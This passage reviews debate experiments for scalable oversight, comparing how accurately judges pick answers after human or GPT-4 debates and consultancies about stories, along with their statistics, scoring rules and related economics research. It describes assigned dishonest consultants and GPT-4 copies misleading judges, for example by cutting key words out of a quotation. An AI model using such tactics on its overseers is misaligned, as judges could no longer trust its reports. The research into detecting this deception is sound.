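How hard it was to argue honestly also depended on the question. When one answer was plainly false, honest writers mostly pointed to facts in the story, while dishonest writers took facts out of context or lied. The researchers thought this put the dishonest side at a strong disadvantage. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible. On those questions, even a better honest writer would have had no decisive fact to quote.

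### Why a later experiment succeeded

Some of the same researchers later worked with Michael and colleagues, whose judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why debate had worked in their experiment but not in the earlier ones.

They thought the earlier debates were too short. In their own debates, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who made a false claim could never be sure of getting away with it. They expected this to produce fewer lies and to give the judge more reason to trust a claim that the opponent had not disputed. Their judges could also ask questions, whereas a judge in the earlier experiments who was puzzled by the bounty hunters could not ask where they came from.

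They also pointed to the small gap in knowledge between writers and judges. A judge who can search the story may learn more from it than from two short arguments, one of them misleading, and may sensibly ignore both arguments. Michael and colleagues say the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the story, but judges in the two-turn experiment had up to five minutes for each answer, so the gap there was probably even smaller. Judges in the new experiment could not open the story.

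All of these explanations are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed the length of the debates, the judge's role and the judge's access to the story at the same time. They also replaced the freelance writers with mostly competitive debaters and chose the questions slightly differently. Any one of these changes could account for most of the improvement, or it may have required several together. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that more skilled debaters help the judge.

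Parrish and colleagues also compared having arguments with having none, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant. Michael and colleagues did not test quotations alone, so debate could have beaten consultancy in their experiment and still been no better than a good set of quotations.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one-turn debates between language models as after two-turn debates. This agrees with the finding that a single round of rebuttals added nothing, but the comparison did not include debates that could go on for as long as the judge wanted.

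Showing the same arguments to judges who cannot open the story would make it easier to isolate the effect of access to it. Parrish and colleagues nearly did this in the pilot for their two-turn experiment. The 32 judges first answered without access to the story, some with arguments and quotations and others with quotations alone, and could read it only afterward. But the researchers used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit, and did not publish how accurate the judges were before they saw the story.

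## Competitive debaters at New York University

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest human debaters they could get, to stand in for future AI systems that argue much better than those of 2023. They recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University during the experiment. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating. Six belonged to the research team, three of whom also had at least a year of competitive debating. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said they had hired half of the debate team.

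The same 19 people also judged the debates. Many would have played the dishonest role themselves and known its tricks, so they were probably harder to fool than most people.

The team ran pilots in autumn 2022 and collected its data from February to August 2023. A human debate took about two hours of people's time in total. Bowman, one of the paper's co-authors, described the work in the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as an intensive effort over many months.

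### The same question with and without an opponent

The experiment used the hidden-text task. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn and consultants up to 1,500, and quotations could fill up to a third of that limit. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely settle the answer. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

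In each round, the judge gave each answer a probability, which the debaters could see. After the session, everyone learned the correct answer and filled in a feedback form. They could find out who else had taken part only after that.

One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy called Pashkov who sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The debaters argued about why he sells them. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance near the United States. After the opening statements, the judge gave the incorrect answer a probability of 70%.

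The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. In another passage, someone reports finding the car and the invoice. The judge noticed that these events came after the sale and that the dishonest debater had not disputed them. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues also ran a consultancy on this question. The consultant argued for the incorrect answer and opened in almost the same words as the dishonest debater, but there was no opponent to bring up the invoice. The judge did not reach the correct answer. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows how an opponent can help but not how often that happens.

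### People and GPT-4

The team also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could take in a whole story at once. Either two copies debated each other or one acted as the consultant, and the judges were still people. In the instructions, the team gave GPT-4 two example sessions with their stories, told it never to concede its answer, and told it more than once not to repeat a quotation.

There were 413 sessions in total. The amount of quotation in the table counts only passages that had not already appeared in the session, and for debates it is the total for both debaters. The maximum is 500 characters per round in every condition.

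| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Share of quotation that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 26% |

The highest accuracy anyone could expect is about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Judges of human debates fell 8.5 percentage points short of this estimated limit.

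Human debates also needed less time and evidence than human consultancies. They ended after about two thirds as many rounds, but each round contained more text, so judges read only about a tenth less. On average, judges had seen 3.5% of the story by the end of a human debate and 5.8% by the end of a human consultancy.

Michael and colleagues think consultants quote more because the judge has little reason to believe anything else they write. In the debate about Pashkov, by contrast, the judge relied partly on the dishonest debater's silence about the invoice.

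### Reading the contrast as skill

With GPT-4, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues explain this by treating GPT-4 as a weak debater and the people as strong ones. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judge accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. On this reading, a more skilled expert helps the judge if there is an equally skilled opponent and misleads the judge otherwise.

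If the two sides in each debate were equally skilled, the self-play formula implies from these debate accuracies that arguing for the correct answer gave GPT-4 an advantage of about 220 Elo points and people about 290. Skill can therefore explain the difference only if people were better than GPT-4 in both the honest and dishonest roles, and their skill helped them more in the honest role.

People were clearly better debaters than GPT-4 in some respects. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and more than a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges said in feedback sessions that it was difficult to get new quotations out of it. They also rated the debaters from 1 to 5. People averaged 2.5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, while GPT-4 averaged 1.6. For quality of evidence, people averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 2.2. Neither difference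 is likely to be due to chance.

These ratings measure skill indirectly. No person debated GPT-4, so there is no win rate between humans and GPT-4. Khan and colleagues later pointed out that Michael and colleagues had not looked at win rates from cross-play.

Judge accuracy also doesn't show a large difference between the debates, because it counts a correct answer given with 55% confidence the same as one given with 99% confidence. Michael and colleagues therefore calculated how much information judges gained per round, on a scale where moving from 50% to complete certainty in the correct answer is one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates, 0.01 from both human and GPT-4 consultancies, and 0.00 from GPT-4 debates. Judges of GPT-4 debates often gave probabilities between 50% and 60%, so many of their correct answers were close to guesses.

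### Consultants who lied

The consultancies give the clearest evidence that people were more persuasive. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. A judge who learned nothing would be wrong half of the time, but consultants could not force the judge to guess by refusing to answer questions. The judge could see which answer the consultant was defending, so refusing would have looked like an admission that it was wrong.

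If half of the human consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% means judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Judges believed GPT-4 less in both roles.

| Consultant | Judge believed the consultant when honest | Judge believed the consultant when dishonest | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | about 88% | 40% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% |

People were about 14 points more persuasive than GPT-4 when honest and 27 points more persuasive when dishonest. Because their advantage was larger when they were dishonest, judges did worse overall with human consultants than with GPT-4.

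Judges chose the correct answer 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest, but only 74% of the time when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie is strong evidence that the consultant is arguing for the incorrect answer, whereas a judge who hasn't caught the consultant lying may still have doubts. With fewer than 40 sessions in each role, the 13-point difference could also be due to chance.

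The judges learned to exploit GPT-4's weakness. In feedback sessions, they recommended asking it to summarise the whole story, because a dishonest GPT-4 might reveal the correct answer. They also recommended asking about the other answer, and treating an argument with few or irrelevant quotations as a sign of dishonesty. They even suggested telling GPT-4 that it would lose the judge's vote unless it replied only with quotations. These tactics would work less well on a competitive debater, who could see why the judge was using them.

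Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's weakness as a dishonest consultant may partly come from being trained with human feedback to be helpful and honest. It may have lacked the motivation to mislead the judge rather than the skill, and the results are consistent with either explanation. Michael and colleagues also note that they may not have found the instructions that would make GPT-4 perform best.

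Judges were right in only 78% of the GPT-4 debates, even though GPT-4 was a poor liar, which should have made the debates easy to judge. The honest copy of GPT-4 probably lost much of the advantage of facing a poor liar because it quoted too little and did not engage with its opponent. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies had no honest opponent to help them, but they could question a dishonest consultant until its answers revealed that it was lying.

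### Is the difference real?

The difference between 84% accuracy in human debate and 74% in human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The rounded figures are consistent with 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. One more correct judgment in a consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

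The evidence that skill caused the difference is weaker still. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between either GPT-4 condition and either human condition. The rise from 78% to 84% in debate and the fall from 80% to 74% in consultancy are each about six points, and differences that large often arise by chance in samples of this size.

If debater skill explains the results, debate's lead over consultancy should be larger with people than with GPT-4. Debate led by 10 points with people and trailed by 2 with GPT-4. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce a gap of 12 points or more over 10% of the time. The difference is in the direction that Michael and colleagues expected, but it could easily be a coincidence.

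The 27-point gap between dishonest human consultants and dishonest GPT-4 consultants is more convincing. If half of the sessions in each consultancy condition were dishonest, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This is only one of several comparisons that someone could pick out after seeing the results, but it fits what the judges reported about GPT-4. So there is fairly good evidence that the people were better liars than GPT-4, but much less evidence that better debaters made the judge more accurate.

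Soon after the study appeared, a commenter on an online forum called it a negative result that the authors had presented as a positive one, and blamed the pressure on academics to publish successes. Only one of the possible comparisons between the four conditions was significant, and barely. The commenter questioned whether the authors had corrected for multiple comparisons. The commenter was already doubtful about debate but had expected a larger effect.

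Michael replied that he did consider the result positive, and the group had already published two papers reporting that debate did not help. They had not corrected for multiple comparisons because their main comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, where they had expected a difference from the start. If they had treated all six pairs of conditions equally, a common correction would have required a p-value below about 0.008.

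Choosing one main comparison in advance is a good reason not to correct for the others. But the team did not develop the consultancy baseline until June 2023, after four months of collecting debates, so the comparison cannot have been part of the design when data collection began. Michael also defends only the claim that debate beat consultancy among people, while the claim about skill depends on the comparisons with GPT-4.

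He also gave reasons why a real benefit might look small. Collecting this kind of data is slow, so the samples were small. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read. A patient judge could also keep questioning a consultant, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat. But the consultants argued for a false answer half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time.

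### Different judges at different times

The two best judges were right in all 36 of their human debates, and the other judges were right in roughly 80% of the rest. A co-author said in the same online discussion that the two were Michael and the co-author. Excluding the best judges after seeing their scores would bias the results against debate, but a few good judges could make one condition look better if they judged more of its sessions.

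Michael and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. It estimates the probability of a correct judgment from the condition, the judge's general ability, and how much better or worse that judge does in that particular condition. They used human debate as the reference and compared the other three conditions with it. Their estimates are in log-odds, which convert to these accuracies for a typical judge:

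| Condition | Estimated accuracy for a typical judge | p-value for the difference from human debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 86% | – |
| Human consultancy | 75% | 0.0487 |
| GPT-4 debate | 79% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 86% | 0.94 |

After this adjustment, human debate still beats human consultancy, but again only narrowly. The model provides no evidence that typical judges did better in human debates than in GPT-4 consultancies. Judges' performance also varied far more in GPT-4 consultancies than in the other settings, perhaps because some judges were much better at getting GPT-4 to reveal when it was arguing for a wrong answer. Because Michael and colleagues compared each of the other settings only with human debate, the analysis does not test whether human consultants misled judges more than GPT-4 did.

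Adjusting for the judge's identity also cannot correct for changes in that judge over time. The team began human debates in February, consultancies in June and GPT-4 sessions in July. By the time the team held regular feedback sessions, the participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to judge consultants and GPT-4. If judges need practice, this would have lowered accuracy in the newer conditions and exaggerated the benefit of human debate. But some human debates took place when everyone was new to the task, which would have had the opposite effect.

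The group of debaters also changed as people joined and left with their university schedules, and some worked much faster than others. The model does not adjust for who was debating or consulting, so part of the difference between human debate and human consultancy could come from having different people in those roles. Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that some stories or questions were much easier to judge than others, but they usually had only two or three sessions per story.

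Usually only two or three participants read a given story, and the debaters had to come from that group, so some human debates must also have been uneven, unlike those between two copies of GPT-4. This probably worked against the human debates, and better-matched people might have done better than 84%.

The human debaters also had months of practice, feedback on their mistakes and leaderboards, whereas GPT-4 had instructions and two examples, so the two differed in skill, experience and motivation at once. Comparing experienced debaters with novices, using the same judges over the same weeks, would have been a better test of skill, but Michael and colleagues did not do this. They also do not report whether the debate team members did better than the other participants.

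### Newer models

GPT-4's results from 2023 are weak evidence of how current models debate. Soon afterwards, Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 with best-of-N sampling and found a benefit from debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged arguments by a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, and the model had no hidden text to quote. Either two copies debated for three turns of up to 100 words each, or one copy acted as a consultant. The judges answered before and after each debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant change, and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy.

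The skill explanation predicts that a persuasive model will be of little use to a judge when the model has no opponent, and these results are consistent with that. They don't confirm it, because the experiment with human judges did not include a weaker debater for comparison. The judges in the debate condition also started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

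## What the honest and dishonest roles demanded of the New York debaters

At New York University, the same people defended correct answers in some debates and incorrect answers in others. Michael and colleagues give some idea of what each role demanded through their scoring rules, a remark about how long debaters took and an analysis of the judges' mistakes, though they did not set out to measure which role took more work.

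### Playing for a place on the leaderboard

A debater's score depended only on the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer at the end. The judge's score depended on the probability of the correct answer, with a small deduction for every round:

debater's score = log2(final probability of the debater's answer)

judge's score = log2(final probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of rounds

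Scores are never above zero, and closer to zero is better. If a debate ends after three rounds, the participants score as follows.

| Judge's final probability for the correct answer | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.16 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.30 |
| 75% | −0.42 | −2.00 | −0.57 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.15 |
| 1% | −6.64 | −0.01 | −6.79 |

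In a debate about a story called "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater lied about the plot. After two rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 75%. The dishonest debater then exposed the lie, and after four rounds the judge's probability had fallen to 1%. The honest debater scored −6.64, the dishonest debater −0.01, and the judge −6.84. The honest debater would have scored −0.42 if the debate had ended after two rounds.

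Michael and colleagues ranked participants by average score on three separate leaderboards, for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and asked everyone to aim for the highest average. Participants who happened to defend more false answers would have fallen behind on a combined leaderboard. A debater could lose most debates and still rank first on the dishonest leaderboard by losing less badly than everyone else.

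Most of the motivation had to come from the leaderboards, because judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores and the paper mentions no bonus for debaters. Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, had paid their freelance writers four or five times as much for persuading a judge to choose a false answer as for persuading one to choose a true answer.

Logarithmic scoring gives a losing debater a reason to keep fighting, because raising the judge's probability from 1% to 2% adds one point, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. It also makes bold lies risky. If a lie leaves the judge 99% convinced half of the time, and the opponent exposes it the other half, leaving the judge at 1%, the liar scores −3.33 on average. A dishonest debater who only confuses matters until the judge is back at 50% scores −1. Someone who cared only about how often they won would have no reason to prefer one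 tactic to the other. A debater who took the leaderboard seriously would avoid the bold lie, so these debates may contain fewer such lies than if only wins had counted.

Debaters faced no penalty for extra rounds. Michael and colleagues worried that a length penalty would lead a debater who expected to lose to try to lose faster, perhaps by making a worse argument. That debater would usually be the dishonest one, so the penalty could have made debate look more reliable than it is. The researchers expected debaters to be efficient anyway, because judges did face a length penalty, which limited their patience.

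The judge's penalty of 0.05 per round was deliberately small. A judge who is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time when that sure, can expect a score of −0.47 before the deduction. At 92%, the expected score is −0.40. Another round is therefore worth the penalty even if it makes this judge only two percentage points more confident. Judges still often stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues suspected that the reason was the time and effort of judging another round, which they had not accounted for.

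Judges of human debates averaged −0.89 points. Adding back the deduction for rounds, which averaged 2.7 per debate, gives the honest debaters an average of about −0.76. That is a modest result for debates in which the judge was right 84% of the time, since the honest debaters would have averaged −1 if every judge had stayed at 50%. The result is partly due to overconfident judges. When judges were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were wrong 12% of the time, and the honest debater lost at least 4.3 points for each of those mistakes. In the other three conditions, the judges averaged below −1, so they would have done better to answer 50% at the start and leave.

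### The slower side

Michael and colleagues mention that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech. A judge who noticed the delay could have guessed who was lying, so the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

This remark is the study's most direct evidence that dishonesty took more work, but Michael and colleagues give no times for either role and do not say how often the dishonest debater was slower. None of the 19 items on the feedback form asked specifically about time or effort. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data from the experiment, but even exact submission times would be a poor measure of work. The team set aside some hours each week for debating, but participants could otherwise take a turn whenever they liked, so a day between two speeches might include only ten minutes of writing.

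The difference between the two roles is a plausible reason for the delay, though. An honest debater can look for passages that show what happened in the story, while a dishonest debater has to find passages that fit a false claim and guess which passages the opponent will quote against that claim.

The simultaneous opening statements made the dishonest debater's task harder. Michael and colleagues used them partly to stop the first speaker from framing the whole debate, and partly to make the dishonest debater come up with a convincing account without seeing the honest one. A dishonest debater who had seen the honest opening could have copied the true parts of the plot and changed only the detail in dispute.

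That protection ended after the first round, when the debater who went second could answer what the other had just written. The judge of "Stalemate in Space" wondered at one point whether one debater, in this case the honest one, seemed better only because they went second.

Michael and colleagues piloted debates in which the judge had no input and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their own argument. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what someone else does not know. An honest debater who has read the story may think a quotation proves their answer when the judge cannot tell who is speaking. Letting the judge ask questions reduced this problem, so it probably made the honest role easier.

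A dishonest consultant had no opponent to answer, but the judge could question them at length. In the debate about the spy Pashkov, the dishonest debater wrote three speeches, while the consultant who defended the same false answer wrote 11. The consultant's judge asked for the beginning and end of the story and the best evidence for the other answer, and finished 60% sure of the false one. After deductions for the 11 rounds, the judge scored −1.87, which was worse than the score for giving up at the start.

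The team's advice to dishonest consultants included saying that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, though appearing compliant could also help, especially if the judge was becoming suspicious. Judges learned to confront the consultant with their own case for the other answer. This made both honest and dishonest consultants try harder to find evidence against it, and gave dishonest ones more chances to make a mistake.

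### What went wrong when the judge was wrong

Michael and colleagues went through the human debates and consultancies in which the judge had picked the wrong answer and marked the reasons, often several for one case. They published percentages, which fit 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The most relevant ones come to these counts:

| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
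| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Honest side said something false and the lie came out | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
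| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

These shares are rough because they come from only 24 debates. If those debates were a random sample of such failures, the true share in which the honest debater used evidence poorly could plausibly be between 28% and 65%.

The consultancy figures also combine two kinds of failure. If half of the consultants were honest, judges wrongly rejected an honest consultant about six times and wrongly believed a dishonest one about 19 times. Only an honest consultant can fail to present evidence for the correct answer, so the five such cases in the table account for most of the six wrongful rejections. The 13 cases in which the judge could not extract key evidence likewise account for about two thirds of the 19 times judges believed a dishonest consultant.

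Judges had to be persistent to get that evidence. In one story, convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", whose bodies are altered for work on other planets. The consultant falsely claimed that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers. When the judge asked for a full passage, the consultant left out the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" from the middle of it. The judge noticed the gap and demanded the missing words. After nine rounds, the judge was 90% sure of the correct answer and scored −0.60. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical for consultancies.

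Michael and colleagues read the error analysis as further support for the idea that skill helps in debate and hurts in consultancy, because better honest debaters should miss less evidence and better dishonest consultants should hide more. The claim about consultants is convincing, since they have no opponent. But a more skilled debater would also be better at defending false answers, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

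If better use of evidence had won honest debaters all 11 debates, judges would have been right in 141 of 154, or 92%, close to the estimated ceiling. This estimate is optimistic because many of the 11 debates had other problems too. But if dishonest debaters had also improved enough to win one in 12 of the 130 debates they lost, the gain would have almost disappeared.

### The mistakes nobody counted

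Michael and colleagues analyzed errors only in debates that the judge got wrong, where the dishonest side won. Dishonest debaters' mistakes are most likely to appear in the debates that the judge got right, which the analysis left out. The list of errors has headings for the judge and the honest debater, but none for the dishonest debater. The 46% figure therefore does not show that honest debaters were more careless than dishonest ones.

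The analysis doesn't show how much missed evidence hurts the honest side either. Perhaps honest debaters also overlooked important evidence in nearly half of the 130 debates they won, in which case missing it may make little difference to the result. To find out, someone would have to apply the same labels to the debates they won and the debates they lost.

In the debate about Pashkov, the judge made a mistake that the analysis leaves out. The honest debater's opening quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest that mentioned a cache of small arms. The judge leaned towards the other side, complaining that the honest debater had not mentioned arms at all, and apologised a round later. Michael and colleagues marked this kind of inattention in nine other debates, but this case does not count because the judge recovered and picked the correct answer.

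Dishonest debaters' mistakes are also harder to recognise. If an honest debater misses a useful quotation, anyone can find it in the story. To show that a dishonest debater argued badly, Michael and colleagues say, a researcher would have to invent a better false argument, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have failed to counter it. The four researchers who analysed the errors had all taken part in the experiment, so they were not neutral, though taking part probably helped them understand the debates.

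### Giving up too easily

Michael and colleagues worried that there might be strong dishonest strategies their debaters could not work out, or that the debaters might "give up too easily". If so, the 84% accuracy was partly because the dishonest side argued weakly.

The New York researchers published five randomly chosen human debates. One was about the population of the Uxen, a people in a story. After the openings, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 75%. The debate then went on so long that a new person took over the honest side. The dishonest debater's next speech was a joke, with some emojis, asking the judge for a vote because it would make the debater happy. The judge's final probability for the correct answer was 99%.

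That speech lowered the dishonest debater's score from −2.00 to −6.64. The debater may have had nothing better to offer, having already admitted that there was little evidence on either side. Still, the scoring rule only motivates debaters who care about their score, and one determined to climb the leaderboard would have tried something, since even holding the judge at 90% would have saved more than three points.

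In another of the five debates, the honest debater made too little effort. Debating "Jupiter's Joke", they said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter, when the thief had hidden them on Mars. The dishonest debater quoted the passage, and the honest debater admitted reading it too quickly. The judge treated the error as a lie and finished 90% sure of the false answer. Two cases are too few to compare the roles, but an honest debater could evidently lose by skimming the story.

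A careless mistake can especially hurt an honest debater. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges should always vote against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because their debaters might misread the story, and asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still tended to turn strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This discourages deliberate lies, but a judge who has not read the story may be unable to tell an honest debater's misremembered detail from a lie.

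In the online discussion of the study, Michael said he thought accuracy in human debates was 84% and not 100% largely because judges and debaters made silly mistakes. He wrote that it was hard to make sure everyone was patient and tried their hardest, even when they were all in the same room, which they weren't always. Debating well also took a long time, and it was easy to miss the best quotation. A co-author guessed that more careful judges could raise accuracy to at least 90%.

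However, more careful judges would not show whether a determined liar could do better. Michael and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to push debaters much harder to win, so that dishonest debaters would find any strong strategies that exist. They thought this might become practical only once AI systems could debate well.

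## Debaters assigned a side they do not believe

The dishonest debaters in New York usually knew that their assigned answer was false, and they had little incentive to try besides a leaderboard. On economists' account, such incentives can work because people don't need to believe in a side to work hard for it, as long as they gain if it wins.

### Paying people to take sides

Courts and governments often give people one-sided jobs. A defence lawyer argues for the client, and nobody expects a minister of industry to defend the environment. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two such advocates can gather evidence for a decision more cheaply than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates this argument as a short model and extends it.

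In the model, a decision-maker chooses between policy A, policy B and leaving things as they are. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. Looking for either reason takes effort and only sometimes turns up evidence. The decision-maker chooses a policy if there is evidence for that policy alone, and changes nothing if there is evidence for both or neither. The decision-maker cannot base a contract on how hard people looked or what they found, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

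This makes it hard to motivate a neutral investigator. Suppose the investigator earns a bonus if the decision is A or B. After finding evidence for A, the investigator will stop looking, because evidence for B would cancel it out and lose them the bonus. If the bonus is instead for leaving things as they are, the investigator can earn it by doing nothing.

An advocate for A, who earns a bonus only if the decision is A, has no such conflict. Let x be the chance that a search finds evidence and K the cost of searching. The advocate wins by finding evidence when the advocate for B finds none, which has a probability of x(1 − x). The smallest bonus that makes the search worthwhile is therefore

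bonus = K / (x(1 − x))

If a search costs $100 and succeeds 20% of the time, the bonus is $625. Each advocate earns it 16% of the time, so the decision-maker pays $200 on average, exactly what the two searches cost. A neutral investigator would be more expensive, even if they had to commit to both searches in advance. The second search would raise their chance of a bonus only from 20% to 32%, so the bonus would have to be at least $833, and the decision-maker would pay about $267 on average.

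The advocates in this model care only about money and effort, not about which side they believe, and they cannot forge or hide evidence. Debaters arguing about a story cannot forge quotations either, but they can leave out passages or misdescribe them. In the model, there may also be good reasons for both A and B, whereas only one answer in a debate experiment is correct. An advocate in the model who finds no evidence has nothing to report, but a dishonest debater still has to make a case. The model gives a good reason to reward each debater for arguing their own side, but it doesn't show that a judge can cope with a debater who is well motivated to lie.

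Beniers and colleagues add a second round of searching, which shows how an advocate can lose motivation partway through. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and stops searching if that pays nothing. The cheapest contract that keeps both searching pays half as much for the status quo as for a win. It costs the decision-maker more overall because advocates can sometimes collect the smaller payment without doing any work. The logarithmic scoring in New York similarly rewarded a losing debater for bringing the judge back to 50%.

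Some advocates may also care about the outcome itself. Kim (2014) found in a related model that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side. If belief works like partisanship, a debater who believes the assigned answer may need a smaller reward to work as hard as one who does not.

### Coming to believe the assigned side

Competitive debaters regularly argue for positions they did not choose. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied how this affects their beliefs at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 proposals, including one to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The organisers assigned sides at random. Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, for a debate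 of about an hour.

The researchers surveyed debaters at the start of the tournament and just before and after each debate. Debaters estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims were true, each of which would help one side. For freedom of movement, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favour of the proposal was to win most of the other debates on it, which measured their confidence in the position separately from their confidence in their own speaking. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the debate.

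Debaters had a financial reason to report their real beliefs. A randomly chosen answer could win them a prize, and their chance of winning was 1 minus the square of their error. For example, someone who gave a claim a probability of 70% had a 91% chance of the prize if the claim was true and 51% if it was false. Under this rule, people maximise their chance of winning by stating the probability they believe.

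At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew their side, the two groups had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the proposal rated the facts that supported it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the other debates. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they divided the money. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

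Hearing the other side did not clearly reduce these differences. After the debate, the gap in beliefs about facts was about 5 points. The gap in confidence, which the researchers measured again only at the online tournaments, went from 7 points to 8. Neither change was statistically significant. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in beliefs about facts was still about 80% as large as right after the debates.

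Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience shifted their beliefs about facts less than half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted just as much. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on either shift.

One cause seems to be the way debaters prepare. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not fully correct for this when judging which side was stronger. This explained an estimated 44% of the shift in confidence, but only 14% of the shift in beliefs about facts.

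The New York debaters also spent their time looking for support for an assigned answer, so some may have begun to believe it. But the tournaments used balanced proposals and facts that debaters could not look up, whereas a debater who has just read where a thief hid some emeralds is unlikely to come to believe that they are somewhere else. Debaters are more likely to persuade themselves on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story. A dishonest debater may be arguing sincerely by the end of such a debate, and a judge watching for signs of discomfort would then see none.

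### Do believers argue better?

Schwardmann and colleagues also compared debaters' beliefs with the scores their speeches received from adjudicators, who were experienced debaters. Beliefs from the start of the tournament are the most informative, because sides were assigned at random and only chance determined whether debaters agreed with theirs. Beliefs measured after preparation could be misleading, since a debater who thinks of good arguments may both speak well and be convinced by them.

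Debaters who initially agreed more with their assigned side earned slightly higher speaker scores, by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of agreement. The p-value was just under 0.10, and the researchers call the result only indicative. If belief affects the scores of experienced debaters who want to win, the effect is probably small.

Two of the same researchers had found a clearer effect in the laboratory, which they described in the Imperfect Cognitions blog post *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020). Participants took an intelligence test and then tried to persuade others that they had done well. They became more persuasive, in both what they said and how they behaved, when the researchers raised their confidence in their results. However, confidence in one's own performance is different from belief in a policy. The other participants could also see and hear the speaker, while a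 judge in a written debate would miss cues such as a nervous voice.

### Models arguing against their own stance

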